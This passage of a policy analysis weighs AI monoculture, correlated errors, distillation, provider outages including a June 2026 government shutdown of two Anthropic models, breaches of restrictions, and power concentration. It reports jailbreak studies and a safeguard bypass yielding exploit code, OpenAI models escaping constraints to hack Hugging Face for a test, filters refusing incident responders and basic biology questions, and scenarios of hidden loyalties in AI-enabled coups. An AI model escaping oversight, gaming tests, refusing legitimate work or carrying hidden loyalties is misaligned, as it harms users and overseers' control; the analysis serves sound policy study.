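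Two models may both give a patient the wrong diagnosis because the case is hard or because they learned from the same data. The cause makes little difference to the hospital, but it matters to someone judging a restriction, because a restriction doesn't make cases hard, and an extra supplier of similar ability would probably fail on the hard ones too. The objection therefore weakens the claim that models copy each other's faults, but it doesn't make a second supplier a more reliable backup.

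*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, September 2026) reported similar results for trading. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 market scenarios, subtracted the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the true value, and correlated what was left for all 21 pairs. Pairs that were more capable, by either of two general ability scores, had more strongly correlated errors. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. Adding more of these models could not bring the variance of the average below 0.010, against 0.021 for a single model, so ρ was about 0.5. Ross and colleagues say their most uncomfortable implication is that buying from more providers doesn't address the main cause.

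There is little evidence on whether models from the same provider make more similar errors. Ross and colleagues tested models from four companies, at most two from each, so no more than four of their 21 pairs can have shared a provider. Only a very large provider effect would have shown up in so few pairs, and Kim and colleagues found a modest one with far more models. In both studies, better models made more similar errors. If that trend has continued, the strongest models of late 2026 may have more errors in common than any that either study tested. Most of the models Ross and colleagues tested were small, and the best was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

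They also simulated a market for one asset, mixing traders that all ran on the same family of models with traders that bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the true value. But when every AI trader received eight comments each round saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, the price in an all-AI market strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. Each simulation used one family of models, so it is unknown whether a mixture would have done better. A mixture would still have read the same false comments, and adding suppliers would not remove that shared cause of error.

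### How few attacks it takes

Attackers deliberately search for shared weaknesses, which makes a low average correlation less reassuring. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this risk as the smallest number of different attacks that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. In a pool of ten, if one attack breaks six models and another breaks three of the rest, two attacks break 90% of the pool and the score for that share is at most 0.2. If every model needs its own attack, the score for breaking all ten is 1.

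Finding the true minimum is impractical for large models, so they approximated it. A program searches for a single attack that works on as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest. The result can overstate how many attacks an ideal attacker would need, but it can't understate it. They wanted to know how the score is affected by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of open-weight models often do this to gain a stronger model's skills cheaply.

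Each attack added a string of text to a harmful request, and a model counted as broken if it gave a harmful answer. The table gives the average number of attacks, across 100 requests, needed to break every model in the pool.

| Pool | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After Claude Opus 4.6's outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
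| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the second teacher in the paper's main experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 appears in a separate appendix test of eight models that other people had already trained on outputs attributed to it. That test used 25 requests for the original models and 22 for their descendants, so it is a weaker comparison.

The main experiments don't prove that the models inherited their teachers' flaws. Extra training can weaken a model's refusals whoever the teacher is, and a pool of individually weaker models is easier to break. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues partly address this with a pool of ten small models, whose individual resistance fell by 5.3% while the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell by 15%. This suggests that the weaknesses had also become more alike. A stronger test would compare these pools with others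 whose members each learned from a different teacher. The six models in the smaller pool also started with no safety training, so the exact numbers may not carry over to commercial products.

Distillation matters for the monoculture argument because it links competitors that look separate. A company that trains its model on a leader's outputs adds a firm to the market and may lower prices, but it may add much less diversity than people would expect from a separate company.

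### Whether one developer can supply its own diversity

Vista's scrambled code raised the hope that one supplier could make its copies fail separately. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) similarly examines whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate machine learning models that rarely all fail on the same person.

Whether systems built on the same models fail together depends on why they fail. Training involves random choices, and if a mistake came from those choices, retraining with new ones may produce a model that avoids it. For learning methods that meet a certain stability condition, Cohen and colleagues proved that the chance of all the models failing together falls exponentially with the number of models trained. If the mistake came from a gap in the data, retraining on the same data doesn't help, because every model has the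 same gap.

One example is a small group of qualified people who happen to be missing from the training data. If the group makes up one person in 1,000 and the dataset has 1,000 people, the chance that it includes nobody from the group is about 37%, and then every model may reject them all. To get that chance below 1%, the developer needs about 4.6 times as much data. The proofs cover simple yes-or-no classifiers, so they don't show how a large language model would behave, but the distinction between accidents of training and gaps in the data probably carries over. A developer can add variety inside its own product, which will help against accidents of training but won't reveal what its data left out. Separate companies that learn from overlapping data may not find out either.

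### The case for monoculture

Some scholars think the fear of monoculture is exaggerated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines the main objections to monoculture, mostly as they apply to hiring. Brian Hedden is a philosopher at MIT, and Manish Raghavan helped prove the 2021 theorem.

The best-known objection is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, the people it ranks low get no job anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without work whether employers use one algorithm or ninety. Different people may lose out, but bias in a single algorithm is easier to find and correct than bias that emerges from ninety algorithms interacting. This is a good answer to the worry about 20% of applicants getting no interview. Kim and colleagues' own simulation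 supports part of it. When each person could take only one job, applicants who found work got jobs they had ranked higher if all firms used one model.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Many separate judges know more between them than one judge does. They answer that a central algorithm could combine all the separate ones, which they call an ensemble monoculture. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, averaging every firm's estimate led to the best hires, with separate algorithms close behind and an ordinary shared algorithm further back. The objection they find most compelling is that a shared algorithm explores too little. If it underrates an unusual candidate early on, nobody else gives that candidate a chance. In their simulations of this problem, separate algorithms again did better than an ordinary shared one. An ensemble made better hires over time than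 separate algorithms and identified the best candidates about as well. They admit that an ensemble may be impractical to build.

Their defence relies heavily on a feature of hiring. A candidate can take only one job, so once the first firm has hired the person the shared algorithm ranks highest, the next firm has to choose someone else, and a mistake about one person doesn't spread to every firm. Hedden and Raghavan point out that film awards lack this feature, because every jury can choose the same actor. Computer security also lacks it, because an attacker who finds a way to make one model leak patients' records can use the same method on every hospital that runs the model. The defence therefore gives little reassurance about the harms that critics of nonproliferation fear most.

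Restricting who can build models matters for ensembles, because someone has to build several different models before anyone can combine them. If a rule leaves only one developer, there are no independently built models to combine. Even a good ensemble can't reduce the variance below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors and σ² is the variance of each model's error.

### More suppliers or more families

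The number of companies is a poor guide to how much diversity a restriction would destroy. An appendix to Ross and colleagues' paper splits each model's error into a part that all models share, a part that only models of the same family share, and a part of its own. Call the variances of the two shared parts P and F. If a very large number of users spread evenly over K families, the variance that remains in their average error is

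P + F/K.

Suppose P is 0.5, F is 0.3 and the total is 1. P is roughly what Ross and colleagues' data imply, and F is a guess. The remaining variance is then 0.8 with one family, 0.65 with two, about 0.58 with four, about 0.54 with eight and 0.53 with ten. Adding the second family reduces the variance by 0.15, more than adding the next eight together. A restriction that cuts the number of families from eight to four raises the remaining variance by about 7%, while one that cuts it from two to one raises it by 23%. The critics' argument is therefore strong against a rule that would leave a country or a sector with a single family of models, and fairly weak against one that cuts the number from many to several.

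K counts families, so a hundred companies that each adapt the same open-weight model count as one, however different their products look. A developer can fix a flaw in a model on its own servers for every customer at once. But if it has published the weights, each company that adapted the model has to install the fix separately, and some never will. Publishing weights widely can create a monoculture too, and Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with Windows applies to it.

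This affects how to judge particular restrictions. A licence that drives out small firms selling adapted versions of other companies' models reduces diversity only slightly. A ban on publishing weights could reduce it more, because it threatens developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which train large models of their own. The clusters that Jo and colleagues found suggest that these developers' models have distinct weaknesses. But to the extent that those models were trained on outputs from the leaders' models, they partly derive from the models that would remain.

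A government can measure much of this before it acts. Leaderboards already put the same questions to hundreds of models, and Kim and colleagues urge their organisers to track how often models err together. An official could compare that rate across the full set of models with the rate among those a proposed rule would still allow, then do the same for attacks that work on several models. If the rates are similar, the rule adds little monoculture. Outages need a separate estimate, since two models that make the same errors can still run in different data centres.

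## What happens when a major provider goes down or is switched off

Two models with different weaknesses can still become unavailable together, because availability depends on where they run and who can turn them off. Most outages are accidents that last an hour or so. But in June 2026, a government order led to two of the world's most capable models being unavailable for more than two weeks. This is the clearest case so far of a restriction causing the kind of failure that critics of restrictions warn about.

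### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

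On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement covered access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, ran a script that evening that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 pm, just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

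The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking its own subscribers wouldn't have been enough, because Anthropic also sells to companies with staff from many countries, and through clouds and resellers with their own customers. The market research company Forrester points out in *Total Recall* that Anthropic would have had to show that its customers could keep foreign users out too. Vercel, a reseller, announced in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it had cut off all its users. A firm that bought Fable 5 through two channels would have lost access through both.

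This complicates the case for the identity checks that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities, it might have kept the models running for Americans. Identity checks let companies restrict some people without shutting out the rest, but they also make such restrictions easier to impose and require companies to collect citizenship records from a very large number of people.

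Customers lost fairly little, mainly because the models were new. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and most companies had not yet built it into their products. Both Forrester and Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) judged the immediate effect on organisations to be limited. All of Anthropic's other models kept working, as did rival companies' models, and Willison received an error message with an instruction to switch to Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

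Security teams objected most strongly. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported on an open letter with more than 40 signatories, led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. They complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Yet they also argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese Kimi models could do what had alarmed the government. If so, defenders had good substitutes for that work, and the order kept little from attackers. The loss was greater for harder tasks. Stamos said that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack, which would leave defenders who needed to simulate one without a substitute. Even that loss may not have been complete, because IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach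 Claims* reported that some American partners in Project Glasswing kept their preview access.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and later on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

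Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had found. It blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often, and those then go to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions. A company that had tested its software with Fable 5 in early June would have needed to test it again in July.

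### Ordinary outages

Accidental outages are much shorter but happen often. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026) records a 35-minute outage on 4 February that affected the company's chatbot, API and coding tool. Kanchwala's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* says another outage, on 24 August, led to more than 1,300 reports from the US and 180 from India on the tracking site Downdetector.

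Customers who lost Fable 5 in June could move to Opus, but some outages affect several models at once. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) describes 78 minutes of raised error rates across Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude Status* (2026) shows Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 failing together on 22 September, with Opus still producing errors after Fable had recovered. Switching to another model from the same company protects customers when one model is withdrawn, but gives much less protection against a technical fault.

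Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% uptime for its API over the 90 days to 10 June, or about 18 hours of downtime, and 99.46% over the 90 days to 26 August, or about 12 hours. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its APIs between December 2025 and March 2026, but that figure is an average over all its models and customer tiers, so some customers may have had more downtime. At Anthropic's two rates, 18 days offline equals six to nine years of ordinary outages. This comparison makes ordinary outages look slightly less serious than they are, because the June order left most of Anthropic's models running.

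Some of the widest failures start with a supplier that most users never deal with. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025, a fault there cut many people off from ChatGPT and Claude at the same time for about three hours, so buying from both OpenAI and Anthropic would not have helped them.

The best-known failure of this kind happened outside AI, on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers and kept them from restarting properly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, which took days. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines still cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, because CrowdStrike's customers included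 many large organisations that other people rely on. A small market share is therefore weak evidence that a provider's failure would do little harm. Recovery should usually be easier than it was for CrowdStrike when an AI model runs on its provider's own servers.

### How much a second provider helps

If each of n providers is down a fraction u of the time and their outages are independent, all of them are down at once a fraction uⁿ of the time. If u is 1%, close to Anthropic's rate before June, three providers are all down one millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year.

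If all three run on the same cloud, they all go down whenever it does. When the cloud is down a fraction c of the time, the customer has no provider for a fraction

c + (1 − c)uⁿ

of the time, and no number of providers can bring that below c. The table shows the expected hours per year without any provider, for u = 1% and c = 0.1%.

| Providers | No shared cloud | Shared cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.6 hours | 96.3 hours |
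| 2 | 53 minutes | 9.6 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours |

If the providers all run on the same cloud, adding a second one prevents about 87 hours of downtime a year for the customer, and adding a third prevents another 52 minutes. A customer with two providers would gain far more by moving one of them to a different cloud than by adding a third on the same cloud.

The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that customers switch instantly. If the 1% of downtime comes as 60 outages a year of nearly 90 minutes each, and switching takes ten minutes, the customer loses ten hours a year to switching, more than it loses to failures of the shared cloud. If switching takes two hours, most outages end before the customer has finished, so the second provider is almost useless.

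It also assumes that the remaining providers can handle the extra customers. If one of five equal providers fails, each of the others needs 25% more capacity to serve everyone. If one of two fails, the other must double its capacity, and AI companies are unlikely to leave that many scarce chips idle. A restriction that reduces the number of providers can therefore make outages worse even when uⁿ is tiny.

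A government with authority over every provider can make them all unavailable at once, as a shared cloud can. If it suspended all of them for 18 days once in ten years, they would be down together about 0.5% of the time, five times the value of c in the table. Nothing like that has happened, and the June order named only one company. But in the same month, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers after a request from the US government. An American customer with accounts at both companies uses separate servers but is still subject to the decisions of the same government.

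### What to check

Anyone judging a restriction should start by looking at the substitutes for each task. Gartner advises companies to separate processes that can run on another model from those that need frontier ability, which may have to go back to human staff. Substitutes must also remain legal under the proposed rule. Forrester recommends that companies explore running models on their own machines, which a ban on publishing weights would gradually make harder. Forrester doesn't think American firms should simply switch to foreign providers, because those providers are subject to their own governments and export controls.

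Many companies already buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic, but they may not be able to move their work quickly from one to the other. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of the gateway software that reroutes requests when a provider fails, points out that existing gateways treat each request separately, so the substitute model receives the latest message without the earlier conversation. Models also behave differently, so Forrester advises companies to test fallbacks in advance and to list every process that depends on one named model. An evaluator could ask hospitals or banks for the date and result of their last fallback test.

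Shared infrastructure is harder to identify. A hospital may know which cloud its AI provider uses without knowing that its records software and appointment system also rely on that provider. Forrester suggests asking suppliers for a list of the AI models in their products. A regulator could combine these lists to find out how much of a sector would stop working if one model or cloud became unavailable, which no single customer can see.

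The evaluator also needs to know who can order a shutdown, and on what terms. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter and had not needed to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress had already asked the Commerce Department, in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), what criteria it would use to restore access and who would decide. The department's legal authority was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review argues that calling this access an export is a stretch, because someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model itself. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, when the models had already been off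 for eleven days. Anyone who depends on a model should assume that a shutdown will take effect before its legality is argued.

### Outages that no restriction causes

Defenders of restriction can object, largely correctly, that most of these failures would happen under any rules. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the models, and operations, all of which are ordinary engineering problems. CrowdStrike's update and Cloudflare's fault also had nothing to do with limits on AI.

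A restriction should be judged by how much downtime it adds. Under the table's assumptions, cutting the number of providers that share a cloud from five to two adds about 53 minutes a year when no provider is available. That is a weak argument against the restriction, unless switching is slow or the remaining two providers lack spare capacity. Cutting the number from two to one adds about 87 hours a year, which a hospital or a power company would certainly notice.

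The objection doesn't cover deliberate suspensions, because they are restrictions. Commerce issued its June letter under existing export law, so a government can switch a model off without a new licensing system, but only if the model is on servers controlled by a company under its authority. Nonproliferation deliberately keeps models on such servers, and much of its appeal is that a dangerous model can be withdrawn. Anthropic disputed the June order but wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

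A restriction can keep that benefit and still do less harm to customers. It could require some notice before a suspension unless the danger is immediate, let hospitals and utilities keep supervised access for a limited time, and state in advance what a developer has to fix to get its model back. Anthropic had to shut off Fable 5 on a Friday evening, and its customers didn't know when, or whether, it would return.

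## What happens when the restriction is breached

A breach gives a dangerous capability to people the restriction was meant to keep out, whereas the June shutdown took AI away from people who relied on it. Critics call restrictions brittle because they expect them to fail suddenly, when society is unprepared. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that one breakthrough in cheap training could be enough to cause a breach, and that the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". There is good evidence that breaches happen, but much less that people protected by a restriction neglect their defences.

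### Why a barrier around a fixed capability wears out

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Helen Toner, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of target for AI policy. A frontier target concerns whatever the best models can do at a given time, such as limiting how many countries can train the largest models. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular level of skill, such as enough to help a novice attack a power grid. Export controls on chips suit frontier targets because the largest computing clusters contain hundreds of thousands of chips, but Toner thinks they are useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement.

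The danger of misuse depends mostly on fixed capabilities, since a pathogen doesn't become less dangerous when better models appear, and a fixed capability gets cheaper to create every year. According to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million by one estimate, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. At that rate, a capability that cost $1 billion to create would cost $10 million after four years and $1 million after six.

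One could reply that the frontier is what matters after all, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases, but not well enough to justify nonproliferation as the overall aim.

Her alternative is to use the adaptation buffer, which she counts from when people can see a dangerous capability coming, not from when a model first has it. In hacking, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by only four to seven months, and *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) puts the usual lag at about eight. The buffer ends even without a leak or theft, which would only end it sooner, perhaps without warning.

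Toner is less opposed to restriction than her title suggests. She favours keeping new frontier models private for months or years, but objects to preventing access indefinitely. She attributes that goal to Hendrycks and colleagues, although they too describe nonproliferation as a way to gain time.

### Breaches so far

In 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of its Llama model on request. A week later the weights were online for anyone to download, as Bernardi and colleagues note.

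Anthropic tried a narrower release in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies in Project Glasswing. A few members of a private online chat group were using the model the day it was announced, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They still had access on 23 April, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. In the same article, security executive David Lindner said that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. The group reportedly launched no cyberattacks, and Anthropic had found no evidence of damage to its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

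Breaches through stolen access and leaked weights differ in how long they last. A company can close an account once it discovers the intruder, but Meta could not recall Llama after its weights leaked. Treating every breach as permanent will therefore overstate the harm from stolen access.

Rivals can also copy a model's skills by distillation, without access to its weights. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to extract billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had argued in April that the abilities of such copies might not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the accusation is right,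 the restriction has been failing gradually since 2024. That shortens the buffer, but it also gives people time to notice, which they would not have if the restriction failed all at once.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped their constraints and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find information that would help them on a test (TechCentral.ie, 2026). No one had stolen the models, and limiting who may hold a model does not protect against the model's own actions. Kapoor and Narayanan had listed the failure of alignment techniques among the shocks that a nonproliferation barrier might not survive.

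None of these incidents caused a catastrophe, but that is only mildly reassuring, because Llama in 2023 could do little harm by later standards and the people who gained access to Mythos seem not to have wanted to do any. The cases support the conclusion of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents. They provide little evidence about how much harm a breach would do with a more dangerous model and more hostile intruders.

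### When a restriction that may fail is still worth having

Suppose the loss is 10 if a breach finds society unprepared, and 3 if there is no restriction and society adapts as capabilities gradually spread. These numbers are invented, but a gap between them is reasonable. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to thresholds, so whether a model is tolerable or too dangerous depends on how much harm the society that receives it can absorb.

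Let q be the chance that the restriction is breached, and assume that it prevents all harm while it holds. A breach causes a loss of 10, so the expected loss is 10q with the restriction and 3 without it. The restriction therefore does better when q is below 0.3. If society also prepares while the restriction holds, a breach causes a loss of only 3. The expected loss is then 3q, and the restriction does better whenever q is below 1.

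Whether a restriction is worth having also depends on how long it must last. With a 10% chance of breach each year, q is 27% over three years and 34% over four. A restriction without preparation for a breach would be worth having for three years but not for four. This illustrates Toner's objection to indefinite nonproliferation, which is that q for a fixed capability keeps rising.

But the 0.3 threshold rests on an extreme assumption, namely that society certainly adapts without a restriction and certainly fails to adapt with one. Let a be the chance that society is prepared without the restriction and r the chance that it is prepared with it. The expected loss is 10 − 7a without the restriction and q(10 − 7r) with it, so the restriction does better while

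q < (10 − 7a) / (10 − 7r).

| Chance of being prepared without the restriction | Chance of being prepared with it | Restriction does better while q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The critics therefore need to show that a restriction makes governments less likely to prepare for a breach. If governments would neglect their defences anyway, the restriction is better than none, even if it is fragile.

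The formula leaves out the harm from concentration. If that harm is 1, the threshold falls from 0.30 to 0.20 in the first row and from 1 to about 0.85 in the last. The loss of 3 may be too low, though, because openness doesn't guarantee gradual spread, and publishing weights gives everyone a capability on the same day. Toner also worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would be a shock with no barrier involved.

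### Whether restriction crowds out preparation

Ee and Kraprayoon use China's response to Covid-19 as their example of a wasted buffer. Strict controls largely kept the virus out for two years, but China's vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and many elderly people hadn't taken them. When the controls ended, a wave of deaths followed. The lack of infections plausibly made vaccination seem less urgent, which would be crowding out. But the United States also used lockdowns, and it spent the time on Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop and distribute vaccines, so restrictions don't necessarily crowd out preparation.

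In AI, the most visible defensive work came after a developer restricted a model. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and Ee and Kraprayoon report that the US Treasury urged major banks to test their systems before the model's public release. The same alarm prompted both the restriction and the preparation. This is evidence against the claim that restriction crowds out preparation, at least among rich organisations with good engineers.

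Hospitals, water utilities and ports have done less well. Ee and Kraprayoon say these organisations chronically underinvest in security, compete for scarce staff and run old systems, and that access to a model would not help them much without people to install and supervise the tools. They cite ARPA-H, a US health research agency that is putting more than $40 million into automated tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, and they would like similar programmes for water, ports and the electricity grid. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May that the federal government had still taken no concrete action even on measures both camps support, such as transparency and auditing.

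This shows neglect, but not that restriction caused it. Hospital security was poor before anyone restricted an AI model. The causation may also run the other way. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, argue that if officials have no tests, standards or defences ready when a dangerous model appears, a crackdown may be the only option left. Countries with weak defences would then have more restrictions, and a simple comparison between countries would make it look as though the restrictions had weakened the defences.

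Climate policy offers a rough parallel. Cutting emissions addresses the source of the problem, as restricting models does, while adaptation, such as building flood walls, limits the damage. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. So efforts to cut emissions have not eliminated funding for adaptation, but nobody knows what its share would have been without them.

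There is better evidence that restrictions can take tools away from defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, its staff first asked closed frontier models to analyse the attackers' commands. The models' safeguards blocked the requests. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* quotes the company's explanation that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company then moved the work to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. A ban that removed such models would have left it with worse options during a live attack. This is one incident, and a developer could fix the problem by verifying incident responders in advance. But Hugging Face is a technically skilled company, and a hospital would probably have found it harder to switch.

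*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how restricting access to an AI model can delay defenders more than attackers. A well-funded attacker may steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers or use a foreign model, while a small defender waits for official access. In the baseline, the attacker takes about 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute and the defender about 1.43. Both times vary randomly, so the attacker gets there first about 58% of the time. These figures rest on assumed rates, not measurements. Commey warns that this imbalance doesn't make release the better policy, because release helps less capable attackers most and can't be undone.

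### Whether there is time to prepare

A head start helps only if defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers obtain the capability. Commey assumes constant rates, so if attackers take A months on average and defenders take D, the defenders finish first with probability A/(A + D). If attackers take six months on average, a defence that averages one month has an 86% chance of being ready first. The chance falls to 50% for a defence that averages six months and 20% for one that averages two years.

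The same restriction may help a lot against hacking but little against biological weapons. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think the makers of important software may have needed only a few weeks after Mythos. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting outbreaks take far longer. Even for software, a few weeks is optimistic for some users, because each organisation has to test a patch before installing it, and models have become better at finding flaws than at helping people fix them.

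Toner also recommends better forecasts, which lengthen the buffer without restriction by letting the work begin before the capability exists. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a good forecast from early 2025, when security researchers predicted that the best score on a test of software engineering would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. Leading models reached about 80%, and Mythos 93%. If a forecast like that let defenders start a two-year project 12 months before the six-month buffer began, their chance of finishing in time would rise from 20% to about 51%. This requires no power over developers, but somebody has to fund the project based on a forecast.

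Work on biological defences should already be under way. Toner judged in 2025 that the forecast was clear enough for models that help novices create known pathogens, and that the buffer for that capability had begun. An official considering a restriction on such models can ask which defences have been started since then and when they will be finished. Toner is not confident that the approach will succeed. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she thinks even well-used buffers may be too short.

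## Who gains power when few may build frontier AI

If a restriction on building frontier AI holds, customers who could once choose among many developers will depend on a few. That gives power to the firms still allowed to build frontier models, the people who control those firms, and the officials who decide which firms qualify. Each group faces different checks. Firms can lose customers to rivals, executives answer to boards and need their employees, and officials face courts, legislatures and voters. A complaint about "concentration of power" is hard to weigh unless we know who gains power and which of these checks the restriction weakens.

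### What a permitted firm can do

A firm without close rivals can raise its prices, but that is its mildest power and the easiest to notice. It can also decide what customers may do with its models. If one of five developers bans a use, its customers can switch to another, but a ban by the only permitted developer has the effect of a law without a legislature's approval. Refusing to serve a particular customer, such as a critic or a would-be competitor, also matters much more when that customer has no other supplier.

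A firm can also keep its strongest model for itself. A company with rivals has a good reason to sell its best model, since customers will otherwise buy from someone else, but that reason weakens as the rivals disappear. If a company's own staff use a much better model than anyone can buy, the company gains an advantage in every business it enters, and in lobbying or hacking if it is willing to do those things. Rules about releasing models don't cover this internal use. Leicht and Phillips-Robins criticize the US government's focus on deployment for this reason, arguing that some of the most serious future risks might come from models that companies use only internally.

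### When leaders need fewer people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that if AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could seize power illegally, or hold on to it, with very little human help.

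Control of frontier AI could give a few people power in several ways. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey no one else. A company's executives could train a hidden loyalty into models that armies and ministries later use, and those models could pass the loyalty on to newer models they help to build. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, weapons design and planning.

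An illegal plan is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. As a rough illustration, suppose a plan needs 200 people and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only ten people, the chance rises to 82%. Real conspirators would choose each other carefully, so both figures are probably too low, but the gap between them would remain large.

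Employees don't always use their power as supporters of oversight would want. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The staff had defeated the directors whose job was to oversee him. Still, the episode shows how much a frontier developer's leaders needed their staff in 2023. A leader whose company ran mostly on AI would need employees less, whichever side the employees took.

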